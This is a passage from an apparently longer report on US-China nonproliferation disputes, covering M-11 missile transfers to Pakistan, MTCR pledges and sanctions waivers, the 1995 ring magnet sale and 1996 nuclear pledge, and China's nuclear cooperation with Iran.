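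Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing that November, the most senior American official to visit publicly since the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. On 17 November, with no Chinese official beside him, he told reporters that the Chinese "intend to observe the MTCR guidelines and parameters", and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9. A Foreign Ministry spokesman in Beijing said only that China "may consider" observing the guidelines. When the Americans asked for a clarification, the ministry changed the wording to "intends to abide".

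The Bush administration wanted the promise in writing. Premier Li Peng did not provide it when he met Bush on 31 January 1992, but Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter the next day, which neither government had published as of 1996. On 22 February the Foreign Ministry said publicly that China would act in accordance with the regime's guidelines and parameters once the United States had "effectively" lifted the sanctions. Washington waived them on 23 March, after nine months, declaring the waiver "essential" to national security.

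The administration went ahead with the waiver despite earlier warnings about Chinese exports. On 31 January, the day Li met Bush, the *New York Times* reported intelligence that China had delivered guidance units for M-11s to Pakistan. A briefing to some senators reportedly described Chinese contracts to sell missile and nuclear technology to Pakistan, Syria and Iran.

### The shipment of November 1992

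In early December 1992, newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had sighted perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. The Clinton administration inherited the decision on sanctions and did not make a finding until August 1993. The finding concerned one shipment, which officials dated to November 1992, eight months after the waiver.

State Department spokesman Michael McCurry said the evidence of a Category II transfer was "unambiguous" but that there was "ambiguity" about a Category I transfer, according to a report by the US government's information agency (Scherr and Dybvik, 1993, *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal*). Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state who made the finding, said she would have chosen Category I, the more serious category, if she had had conclusive evidence that Pakistan possessed an M-11.

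In its notice, the State Department (1993) named China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry and ten of its subsidiaries, among them China Precision Machinery and China Great Wall. Some accounts therefore put the number of Chinese entities at ten and others at eleven. The notice also named Pakistan's Ministry of Defense. The Category II penalties were to last two years. Under the Helms amendment, they also applied to related work by the Chinese government. Existing licences remained valid.

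All eleven Chinese entities answered to the State Council, so it is hard to blame the sale on a firm acting outside government control. But this does not show which officials approved the shipment.

In MacNeil/Lehrer News Hour's *US Open to Dialogue with China on MTCR Related Sanctions* (1993), Davis described her talks in Beijing. When she presented the American evidence, Chinese officials said they had not violated their MTCR commitments and asked her to trust them. She agreed with the interviewer that they had not denied the specific transfers. China's defence was apparently that the M-11 fell outside the MTCR's limits, so selling it could not break the pledge. Wolfsthal answers that China knew for certain, when it made the pledge, that Washington took it to cover the M-11. The Chinese reading is therefore possible but not very candid, because China had let the United States make concessions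 in return for a promise that it privately understood to be narrower.

### Satellite launches as leverage

The sanctions mattered to China mainly because they affected satellite launches. Satellites were not on the MTCR's list, but some of their components were, and China Great Wall was under sanctions. Davis said that, in practice, China could no longer launch American satellites or satellites with American components.

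A 1989 agreement allowed China to launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994 at prices close to those of Western competitors, about $40 million to $50 million for a typical launch. Two or three launches would have earned roughly as much as the $98 million in M-11 payments disclosed in press leaks. The Ministry of Aerospace Industry oversaw both the launch company and the missile exporter, so the penalty fell on the organisation that had profited from the sale.

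The sanctions also hurt American companies. The State Department estimated that the sanctions would affect $400 million to $500 million of American exports a year. The Aerospace Industries Association argued that they blocked commercial products with no use in China's weapons programmes. Hughes Aircraft, which was negotiating satellite sales to China, lobbied hard for an exemption, as did Martin Marietta, and the Commerce Department supported them. Hughes's chairman said in a speech that he had asked President Clinton to review the sanctions. Opponents replied that an exemption for satellites would badly damage American credibility.

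The administration soon signalled that it wanted to lift the sanctions. One week after the finding, Assistant Secretary of State Winston Lord said the United States was ready to discuss doing so "at any time". In November 1993, on the eve of Clinton's meeting with President Jiang Zemin in Seattle, the administration formally offered a waiver in return for a more detailed promise. Jiang agreed only to "discussions". The administration also weakened the sanctions by moving the licensing of three satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but Wolfsthal saw no noticeable effect on Chinese behaviour. China had little reason to concede much while American companies were pressing its case in Washington.

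### The F-16s for Taiwan

Chinese officials linked the missile dispute to US arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States had said it would not increase the quality or quantity of those sales and intended to reduce them gradually. In 1992 the Bush administration decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. China walked out of talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on limiting conventional arms sales. It also refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the decision.

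Wolfsthal suggests that China may have shipped the M-11 items in direct response to the F-16 sale, hoping to force the United States to cancel it. Both sales went ahead, so if that was the plan, it failed. Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, likewise lists retaliation over Taiwan among the reasons China might choose not to enforce its commitments.

The F-16 decision could well explain the timing of the November 1992 shipment, but not the 1988 contract, the launchers that intelligence agencies had spotted in 1991, or the guidance units that China had reportedly delivered by January 1992. It seems more likely that China had a sale to complete and that the F-16s removed a reason to hold back. China did have a fair complaint about the communiqué, and Wolfsthal thought the United States should admit it. Wolfsthal proposed a trade in which Washington would restrict sales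 of advanced aircraft in the region and China would accept a clear ban on the M-11. Neither government took up the proposal.

### "Inherent capability" and the statement of 1994

The dispute over whether the M-11 fell under the MTCR concerned the missile's range and payload. The regime's strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The M-11 reportedly had a range of 280 km with a payload of 800 kg, and China consistently argued that this range put it below the 300 km threshold.

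A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so whether the M-11 fell under the rule depended on its range with a 500 kg payload. Cutting the payload from 800 kg to 500 kg would need to add only 20 km, or 7 percent, to the missile's 280 km range for it to reach the 300 km threshold. American officials calculated that it would exceed 300 km with the lighter payload.

Under this reading of the rule, called "inherent capability", the test is the missile's maximum range with a 500 kg payload, whatever range and payload the seller advertises. Otherwise, a seller could exempt almost any missile by quoting its range with a heavy enough warhead. The 500 kg figure came from an intelligence estimate that a country's first nuclear weapons would weigh at least that much. The regime's founders wanted to know how far a missile could carry a nuclear weapon, and its range with a heavier conventional warhead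 would understate that distance.

On 4 October 1994, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Qian Qichen signed a joint statement in Washington. China agreed that, once the United States had waived the 1993 sanctions, it would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a fact sheet issued that day, based the test on the energy a missile could generate, regardless of its "demonstrated or advertized" performance. Christopher said that the ban also covered any missile that a buyer could adapt to meet the threshold. This ruled out an argument some American officials had made in December 1992, that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the M-11s before delivery.

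The statement settled the rule but did not mention the M-11, and Wolfsthal noted that no Chinese official ever publicly conceded that the missile was covered. Some American officials privately worried about this. However, to exclude the M-11 after October 1994, China would have had to argue that removing 300 kg of payload added less than 20 km of range, a much weaker position than citing the range in a sales brochure.

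In August 1993 the administration had asked for a binding agreement under which China would follow the MTCR's current guidelines and its full control list, known as the Annex. It settled for a political pledge about complete missiles, with "in-depth discussions" on the rest to follow. According to Scherr (1994), in *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, Christopher described a "global and verifiable" ban that covered missiles and their components. The pledge was global, and for complete missiles it was stricter than the MTCR, which sets only a strong presumption against such exports. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the ban did not mention missile technology, the subject of both rounds of sanctions. The published terms also did not provide for any inspections.

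The waiver took effect on 1 November 1994. The State Department's *Waiver of Missile Technology Proliferation Sanctions on Foreign Persons* (1994) again gave the ground that it was "essential to the national security". The sanctions would have expired the following August anyway, so the United States was giving up less than ten months of penalties, which may partly explain why it got so little in return. The sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry stayed in place until they expired.

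### The crates at Sargodha

By 1995 most of the US intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were stored in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air force base. According to leaks to the *Washington Post*, the evidence consisted of intercepted communications, reports from human sources and satellite photographs of the crates. No photograph showed a missile outside its crate. In June 1996 newspapers reported that the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US agencies, had concluded that Pakistan had deployed the missiles.

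Under American law, the penalty depended on what the crates held. Components would make it a Category II transfer, for which China had already received sanctions and a waiver, while missiles would make it a Category I transfer, which required harsher penalties. McCurry had explained in 1993 that Category II sanctions reduced only American exports to China, while Category I sanctions would also affect Chinese exports to the United States. After Congress put satellites back on the munitions list in 1998, a Category I finding would also stop satellite exports.

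Officials who knew the intelligence became more open about it over time. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2001) records their statements. In March 1998 the State Department acknowledged concerns about reports of M-11s in Pakistan but said it had made no determination. That June, Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told senators that China had delivered 34 of the missiles in November 1992. A month later the Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress had set up to assess missile threats, reported that China had transferred complete missiles. On 9 September 1999 the CIA stated publicly that "Pakistan has M-11 SRBMs [short-range ballistic missiles] from China". Five days later the State Department replied that sanctions required a "high standard of evidence" and that it still had not made a determination.

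There is a reasonable case for this caution, because an intelligence judgement can rest on probabilities, while a sanctions determination is a legal act against named companies. Nobody had publicly produced a picture of a missile, either. But the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, later said that the department insisted on a high standard of proof partly because of the serious "national security, foreign policy, and economic consequences" of sanctions. Some critics said at the time that the administration was simply avoiding a determination, and the CIA's 1999 statement makes it hard to disagree with them.

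### The finding and waiver of November 2000

Congress forced the Clinton administration to decide on M-11 sanctions. According to the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, Senator Jesse Helms agreed in 1999 to let the Senate confirm Robert Einhorn as the State Department's senior nonproliferation official if the administration made that decision within six months. The Senate confirmed Einhorn in November 1999. In February 2000 the administration stopped processing licences for satellite launches in China to press Beijing over missile exports. Einhorn and Gary Samore of the White House staff then negotiated for months, and Clinton and Jiang approved the result at a summit in Brunei.

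China and the United States announced the deal less than an hour apart on 21 November 2000. China's Foreign Ministry said that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined as missiles that could carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km (text published by Outlook India). China also promised to publish a list of missile-related and dual-use items that exporters could not sell without a licence, and to apply "special scrutiny and caution" even to items not on the list (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

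In return, the United States waived the sanctions it would have had to impose for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. It resumed work on satellite licences and agreed to discuss extending the two countries' agreement on commercial launches, which was due to expire in 2001.

Boucher announced the finding at the same briefing. Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000) records him saying that Chinese entities had transferred Category I items to Pakistan, "that is, complete missiles, their major subsystems, or their production facilities", as well as Category II items. He would not give more detail. Later accounts usually treat this as a finding that China had sold complete missiles, as the Congressional Research Service did in its 2015 report. That is the most likely reading, given what the CIA had said the year before. But the word "or" means the finding could have rested on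 subsystems or factory equipment, and no official description of the crates' contents is public.

China avoided the full Category I penalties, including the import ban, but the notice in the Federal Register (2000) imposed them on Pakistan's defence ministry. Boucher admitted that this would have very little economic effect, since Pakistan was already under other sanctions. When a reporter asked whether the Chinese government had known about the sales, he said he could not answer.

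China's motives are uncertain. American officials told Scoblic that Beijing may have wanted to acknowledge the administration's work that autumn in getting Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Senator Fred Thompson had also tried to attach a bill requiring new proliferation sanctions to the trade legislation, and Senate Republicans were threatening to try again.

### The third round, September 2001

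In July 2001, months after the new pledge, the *Washington Post* reported that the new Bush administration had formally protested to China about missile exports continuing throughout the year. On 6 August the *Washington Times*, citing intelligence officials, reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components since January. The parts were for the Shaheen-1, with a range of 750 km, and the Shaheen-2, with a range of 2,000 km. China's Foreign Ministry said the intelligence had been "fabricated out of thin air".

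American and Chinese experts met on 23 August without resolving the matter. On 1 September the United States imposed Category II sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and on the buyer, Pakistan's state-owned National Development Complex. Pakistan called the decision unjustified. Its foreign secretary had said in August that China had transferred no missile technology "in recent years".

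*Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation* (Wagner, 2001) describes the Chinese seller as privately owned. If that is right, it was a different kind of supplier from the aerospace ministry of 1993. China had not yet issued the missile export rules it had promised in November, so it is unclear how strictly any Chinese regulation applied to the company. The public evidence does not show whether Beijing lacked the means to stop the shipments or chose not to stop them.

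The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2001) extended the penalties beyond one company to related Chinese government work, as in 1993. The sanctions again stopped American satellite exports to China, which had enjoyed the main benefit of the 2000 deal for a little over nine months. The United States did not waive the sanctions this time, and they ran for their full two years. China published its missile control list in August 2002.

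### What China promised each time

| Pledge | Form | What China promised | What it left out | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | Oral assurance, unpublished letter and Foreign Ministry statement | To act in accordance with the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" | Any mention of the M-11; a list of the components covered | Waiver of the 1991 sanctions |
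| 4 October 1994 | Signed joint statement | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | An explicit ban on components, factory equipment and technical help | Waiver of the 1993 sanctions |
| 21 November 2000 | Statement by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Not to help "in any way" with developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; to publish a control list | Any mention of the MTCR; a firm date for the list; cruise missiles | Waiver for past transfers; return to normal satellite licensing |

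The wording of China's pledges became more precise over time, but it still did not clearly cover the missile components China was exporting. The United States sanctioned China in 1993 for sending components, yet the 1994 ban covered only whole missiles. In the 1994 statement China also reaffirmed the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", which might be taken to include components, but the two governments had never clearly agreed that they did. In 1996 the State Department said that China would control exports in line with both the guidelines and the Annex, which lists the components. According to a Senate report of September 2000, however, the department had also argued to Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the Annex. Without the Annex, there would be no agreed list of components for China to restrict.

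The words "in any way" in the 2000 pledge closed this gap. If the American finding of September 2001 is correct, the shipments to the Shaheen programmes were plainly the kind of help that China had said it would not give, and the dispute shifted from what China had promised to whether it could or would enforce the promise. Yet the 2000 pledge was weaker in form than the 1994 one. Qian had signed a commitment about what China would not export, whereas in 2000 a spokesperson stated what China had "no intention" of doing. None of the three pledges was a treaty, and none gave the United States a right to inspect anything. When asked about verification in 2000, Boucher could point only to further consultations.

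### From missiles to factories

China appears to have stopped selling complete missiles to Pakistan. Oehler dated the delivery of the 34 M-11s to November 1992, and the United States has not publicly identified a later delivery of complete missiles. Yuan told a congressional commission in October 2001 that China had shifted from complete missile systems towards components and technology, and was supplying fewer countries.

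American pressure probably deserves some of the credit, and the best evidence is China's dealings with Syria. Syria is thought to have paid a deposit for M-9 missiles in 1988, and Baker said the 1991 pledge covered the M-9. By 1996 there was no public sign that China had delivered any, so it seems to have given up the sale. Even so, American officials reportedly had intelligence in early 1992 that China had sent Syria about 30 tons of chemicals for making solid missile fuel.

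The pledge is harder to believe in Pakistan's case, because Pakistan may already have received the missiles it ordered and now wanted to build its own. A secret US intelligence estimate, leaked to the *Washington Post* in August 1996, reportedly concluded that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory near Rawalpindi. Construction had allegedly begun in 1995, the year after the joint statement. Analysts disagreed about whether the plant would make complete M-11 copies or only major components. China called the report "entirely groundless", but in November 1997 the US defense secretary confirmed that the plant existed. Newspapers reported in 2000 that China was building a second one.

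China could help build factories like these without breaking the 1994 ban that Qian had signed, because the ban covered only ground-to-ground missiles. Under Boucher's definition, production facilities for such missiles belong in Category I alongside the missiles themselves. A factory is arguably the more dangerous export, since it can keep producing missiles after the supplier stops helping.

Chinese help also went beyond the M-11. The CIA reported in August 2000 that Chinese entities had given Pakistan's ballistic missile programme "increased assistance" during 1999. In September 2001 it reported "significant assistance" in the second half of 2000, including help with mass-producing short-range missiles and developing the Shaheen-2, which has about seven times the M-11's range. Ten years of sanctions and pledges had ended sales of the M-11, which could barely reach 300 km, but Pakistan,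 with Chinese help, was developing a missile that could reach most of India. Chinese suppliers remained involved long afterwards. The American missile sanctions of September 2024 also covered a Pakistani company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Deny Missile Tech Export Licenses for 3 Companies, 1 Person* (2024).

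## The 1995 ring magnet sale and the 1996 pledge

After a Chinese state company sold Pakistan parts for enriching uranium, the United States made no finding against China. On 11 May 1996, China promised in a single sentence not to assist nuclear facilities that the IAEA does not inspect. In the missile disputes, by contrast, Washington repeatedly waived sanctions in exchange for Chinese pledges. The nuclear promise seems to have held better than the missile pledges, although US intelligence agencies were still reporting links between Chinese companies and Pakistan's nuclear programme 15 years later.

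### The sale

A Chinese company sold about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuge bearings to A. Q. Khan's unsafeguarded laboratory at Kahuta, Pakistan. Kan identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The magnets cost about $70,000, or $14 each, and reportedly arrived in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995.

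Bill Gertz, the *Washington Times* reporter who broke the story on 5 February 1996, later wrote in an article for the Hoover Institution that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had learned of the deal in December 1995. Gertz is a harsh critic of the Clinton administration, but the State Department confirmed the main facts in January 1997, when it reported that "a Chinese entity" had sent Pakistan "a large number of ring magnets" for its enrichment programme. Einhorn (1997), in *Statement of Robert J. Einhorn*, told the Senate that the United States had "compelling information" about the transfer and that the magnets were "custom-built". The evidence for this sale is therefore much better than the evidence for most of the other transfers to Pakistan.

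It is less clear how much the magnets helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* called them relatively low-tech items, also used in stereos and windscreen wipers, and reported that US officials tacitly admitted Pakistan could make its own. A trade journal described them as a reserve supply for Kahuta. Gertz called the sale a major boost to Pakistan's weapons programme, but his article also said Pakistan already had an estimated ten to fifteen unassembled nuclear devices. The magnets probably helped Kahuta keep running or expand, but did not give Pakistan a new ability.

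### Why so small a sale mattered

China had joined the NPT in March 1992, so this sale, unlike the transfers of uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, could violate the treaty. Chinese officials replied that ring magnets were not on the trigger list, and the Americans agreed. This was an odd defence, since China did not yet belong to any of the groups that kept such lists. It also addressed only Article III, the one article to which the trigger list applies. Article I's ban on helping with nuclear weapons covers unlisted goods too. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1996 that the sale apparently violated the treaty, while American negotiators said only that it went against the treaty's spirit.

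The sale also put nearly $10 billion of American business at risk, the *Washington Post* reported, more than 100,000 times the price of the magnets. The US Export-Import Bank lends money and guarantees loans so that foreign customers can buy American goods. The Export-Import Bank Act would have ended this financing for China if the secretary of state found that the country had wilfully helped Pakistan get a bomb. James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, later told senators that the sanction was "not tailored to the infraction". Much of the cost would have fallen on American exporters, so the administration had a strong reason not to make that finding.

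The news was also awkward for American policy towards Pakistan. In 1995, while the magnets were being delivered, the administration had lobbied Congress to let Pakistan receive more than $370 million of American military equipment. Pakistani officials said at the time that Pakistan had stopped enriching uranium for weapons. Senator Larry Pressler (1996), in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, argued that Congress would not have agreed if it had known about the magnets, and he asked President Clinton to stop delivery of the equipment. In April the administration notified Congress that it was going ahead.

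### The argument over who knew

Because the law required a wilful act by a country, the case depended on whether Chinese leaders had known about the sale. CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office, which all had an interest in promoting trade, said there was no solid proof.

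Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. Westinghouse had deals pending with the seller's parent corporation. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) to Work with Westinghouse on Advanced Reactor*, Westinghouse had spent about $400 million, including $63.9 million of federal money, developing a new reactor. Officials considered imposing sanctions and immediately waiving them, or punishing only the Chinese nuclear corporation.

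At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher gained time by telling the Export-Import Bank to suspend new financing for China for one month. Gertz notes that the freeze did not affect loans the bank had already approved. In mid-April the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft. Einhorn, then a deputy assistant secretary of state, later said that the bank had approved no loans to China for three months. His account fits the April guarantee only if the bank had informally stopped lending by January.

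China's answers changed between January and May. In January, according to Gertz, the nuclear corporation said it had "no information" about a sale. In February, a vice foreign minister did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation", while a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the reports as "rumors". By May, Chinese leaders were saying that they had not known about the sale.

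Einhorn defended this last answer at the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997). He said China treated ring magnets as ordinary commercial goods and its state companies often exported dual-use items without asking anyone senior, so a sale of this size could easily have escaped notice. He also said China claimed to have removed and penalised the official in charge of the company that made the sale. Asked whether the official had broken Chinese law, Einhorn said he thought the official was punished because the publicity had embarrassed China.

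Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, answered that governments act through their employees. He said an arm of the Chinese government had made the sale, so at least mid-level officials knew. The China National Nuclear Corporation reported directly to the State Council under Premier Li Peng. It is plausible that Li never heard of a $70,000 order, but hard to believe that nobody at the company realised what custom-built magnets for Khan's laboratory were for. Under the administration's reading of the law, the ignorance of China's leaders was a complete defence. Congress responded later in 1996 by adding language on "persons" to the Export-Import Bank Act.

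Under questioning from Senator Carl Levin, Einhorn also corrected his statement that the State Department had found no wilful help by the Chinese government. He agreed that the department had been unable to determine whether the help was wilful.

### The settlement of May 1996

According to the *White House Report, Tuesday, April 2* (1996), Christopher was in "the final stages" of establishing the facts. He discussed the case with Foreign Minister Qian Qichen in The Hague on 19 April. By then the administration had other reasons to avoid a dispute with China. China had fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in March, and Washington had sent two aircraft carriers. The administration also wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea and was about to decide whether to penalise China for pirating American software and films.

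On 10 May the State Department announced that there was "not a sufficient basis" for a determination that would lead to sanctions. Its spokesman, Nicholas Burns, described three Chinese assurances:

- China would not assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities.
- The Chinese government had been unaware of any transfer of ring magnets.
- China's policy would rule out future sales of ring magnets to such facilities.

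The two governments would also hold consultations on export controls. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the president's spokesman said China would publicly confirm the first and second assurances the next day. When a reporter asked what the United States had given in return, McCurry said, "we gave nothing". That was true only in the sense that Washington made no new concession, since China escaped a formal finding and the bank went back to considering loans as usual.

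On 11 May an unnamed Foreign Ministry spokesman made a short statement, which CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996) quoted from China's state news agency. He repeated that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons and that its nuclear cooperation was only for peaceful purposes. The pledge was one sentence: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." He did not mention ring magnets, so China did not publicly admit the sale, and he did not say who had known about it. The evidence for the second and third assurances is the American account.

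The pledge also left out several other things:

- **Suspect countries that accept safeguards:** China could still sell nuclear technology to Iran, whose declared facilities the IAEA inspected. American officials reportedly said that China had refused repeated requests for a broader public promise.
- **Full-scope safeguards:** China could go on building the inspected power reactor at Chashma while Pakistan kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors.
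- **Existing contracts:** the sentence did not say whether China could complete deals it had already signed.
- **The meaning of "assistance":** it was unclear whether the word covered advice and visits by technicians as well as goods.
- **Enforcement:** the agreement had no procedure for checking compliance, and Burns said only that the United States would monitor it.

Senator Ted Stevens complained that China had merely repeated its existing policy. The complaint had some basis, since China had said for years that it required safeguards from its nuclear customers. But the 1996 pledge went further than Article III of the NPT. The word "assistance" is broad enough to cover even an ordinary magnet sold to an uninspected plant, so China could no longer defend such a sale by saying that the item was not on the trigger list. China issued nuclear export regulations the following year.

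### The furnace and Khushab

The first challenge to the pledge came within months. On 9 October 1996 the *Washington Times*, citing a CIA report, wrote that the company that sold the magnets had also sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. Chinese technicians were reportedly preparing to install the equipment that September. The newspaper also reported that the State Department had sent China a protest note on 30 August, according to the antinuclear information service WISE.

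The CIA report reportedly added that the sale "probably" needed senior government approval and that Chinese officials planned to conceal where the equipment was going. If so, China could not excuse this sale by claiming ignorance, as it had with the magnets. The State Department replied that it had not concluded that China violated the May pledge. It did not say publicly whether the transfer took place before 11 May, which would determine whether the pledge applied. If the reported dates are right, Chinese technicians were helping an unsafeguarded facility four months after China promised not to, perhaps under an older contract.

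The *Washington Post* reported that the equipment was for the unsafeguarded reactor at Khushab, which Pakistan built to produce plutonium. A trade journal had reported suspicions in 1994, two years before the pledge, that China was helping to build this reactor. The reactor reportedly started up in April 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former American officials suspected in 2000 that China had also equipped a secret plant at Khushab to make heavy water, which the reactor needed to operate. Clinton administration officials reportedly denied that China was involved but said they did not know where the plant came from. The Khushab allegations remain suspicions in press reports, and no public American finding supports them.

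### The later record

American agencies disagreed about the pledge's first year. In April 1997 Einhorn told the Senate that Beijing seemed to be taking the pledge seriously. He said there was "no basis to conclude" that China had broken it, although Washington had raised "certain activities and incidents". Two months later the director of central intelligence reported to Congress that in the second half of 1996, after the pledge, China had been the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

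The two statements are hard to reconcile. The intelligence report did not identify the goods, and some may have come from older contracts. Einhorn also had a reason to judge China generously, because he hoped that Clinton would soon certify its record and so allow American companies to sell it reactors. Yet he went further in another statement, which appears in the Nautilus Institute's *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* (2015), saying that the United States knew of no transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since the pledge. A single documented shipment would have disproved that claim.

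Later official reports described a much weaker connection. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that "some contacts" continued in 1998. The intelligence reports covering the first halves of 2001 and 2003 said only that continued contacts could not be ruled out. In February 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified that Chinese entities "remain involved" with nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without their government's knowledge. The report for 2011 still associated Chinese entities with Pakistan's nuclear programmes. It was the last in the series because Congress then repealed the reporting requirement. The change in wording suggests that large-scale state help had ended, but it could also mean that the agencies had less evidence or that the help had become harder to detect.

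On 28 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added a China-based company to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. The department cited "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities", almost exactly what China had promised in 1996 not to provide. The Congressional Research Service, which reported the listing, does not name the company or describe what it supplied. Its May 2026 briefing mentions no later American penalty over Chinese nuclear supplies to Pakistan.

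The Commerce Department listed the company almost 29 years after China made its pledge. It made a finding against the company but did not accuse the Chinese government of arranging the supply. Whether the supply breached the pledge depends on whether China promised only to stop its own assistance or also to stop assistance by its companies. The Americans plainly wanted the broader promise, since the dispute had begun with a sale that Chinese leaders said they knew nothing about. Einhorn told senators in 1997 that a government's failure to control its exporters over a long period would become "a conscious act of neglect".

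## Nuclear cooperation with Iran and the 1997 bargain

China's May 1996 pledge did not affect its nuclear sales to Iran, because Iran belonged to the NPT and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities. The United States wanted China to stop those sales too. In October 1997 China promised to finish two small projects and start nothing new, and President Clinton put into effect a dormant agreement that let American companies sell reactors to China. China's state nuclear industry seems largely to have kept the promise, but Chinese traders later reportedly supplied Iran's enrichment programme.

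### What China sold

China had a good legal case for the sales. The NPT allows members that have renounced nuclear weapons to buy civilian nuclear technology. CIA director James Woolsey said in 1993 that China's nuclear cooperation with Iran was consistent with the treaty but "of concern". In 1996 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that China had met its legal obligations.

American officials objected because they believed Iran was secretly seeking a bomb. Iran had so much oil and gas that it hardly needed nuclear power. Iraq had already run a hidden weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities, and even inspected projects would train Iranian engineers and could provide cover for other purchases.

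According to Medeiros, the two countries signed a protocol on nuclear cooperation in June 1985, when Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, later Iran's president, visited Beijing. It covered training and equipment, all under safeguards. These are the main deals that followed:

| What China supplied or agreed to supply | Date of the deal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training for Iranian nuclear engineers | From the mid-1980s | Fifteen engineers from Isfahan reportedly trained in China in secret from 1988 |
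| Isotope separator (calutron) | 1989 contract | Delivered; IAEA team saw it in 1992 |
| Small research reactors, including a miniature one at Isfahan | 1991 contract for the miniature reactor | Supplied under safeguards; China could finish the last one after 1997 |
| 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium | 1991 | Delivered; IAEA confirmed it only in 2003 |
| Research reactor of 20 to 30 megawatts | By 1992 | China cancelled it in 1992 |
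| Two 300-megawatt power reactors | 1992 agreement, 1993 contract | China suspended the deal in 1995 and cancelled it in 1997 |
| Uranium conversion plant at Isfahan | 1995 contract | China cancelled it in 1997; Iran was building one by 2003 |

The small research reactors mattered least. The Clinton administration told Congress that none posed a direct risk because they did not produce significant amounts of plutonium, although some could teach Iranians design principles of "some, albeit marginal, utility" for a larger reactor. Washington worried most about the conversion plant, which would have made the uranium hexafluoride Iran needed to enrich uranium for reactor fuel or a bomb. The seller was reportedly the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, which had also sold Pakistan the ring magnets.

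In July 1991 the press counsellor at China's Washington embassy wrote to the *Washington Post* that China had "struck no nuclear deals with Iran". That November, after Iran had reported buying Chinese nuclear technology, China's Foreign Ministry acknowledged contracts for the separator and the miniature reactor. One of them dated from 1989, so the July denial was false. China considered the sales legal and peaceful, but hiding them made Washington more suspicious of them.

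### The inspectors' visit and the unreported uranium

The separator caused particular alarm because inspectors had just discovered that Iraq was using similar machines to enrich uranium. In February 1992 an IAEA team visited six sites in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team found no proof of weapons work. The Chinese separator was set up to produce stable isotopes and could not enrich uranium at the time. The miniature reactor was unfinished.

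However, the visit was limited and Iran had agreed to it in advance, and the team could judge only what it saw. Sceptics noted that Iraq had also started with one small separator. In 1995 the *Washington Times* reported that Chinese technicians had built an enrichment system of this type at Karaj, near Tehran. That allegation relies on the newspaper's account of confidential reports to Rafsanjani, which is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

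IAEA inspectors did not know in 1992 that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium the year before. The shipment consisted of 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride and 400 kg each of two other uranium compounds. Iran did not acknowledge it until February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that an unnamed "supplier State" had recently confirmed the transfer after repeated enquiries. A State Department official identified the supplier as China, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

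Iran should have reported the uranium, because its safeguards agreement required it to declare any import of nuclear material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Iran replied that it had thought the quantity too small to count. The IAEA rejected this, saying that the agreement exempted small shipments only from advance notice and that Iran still had to report them when they arrived.

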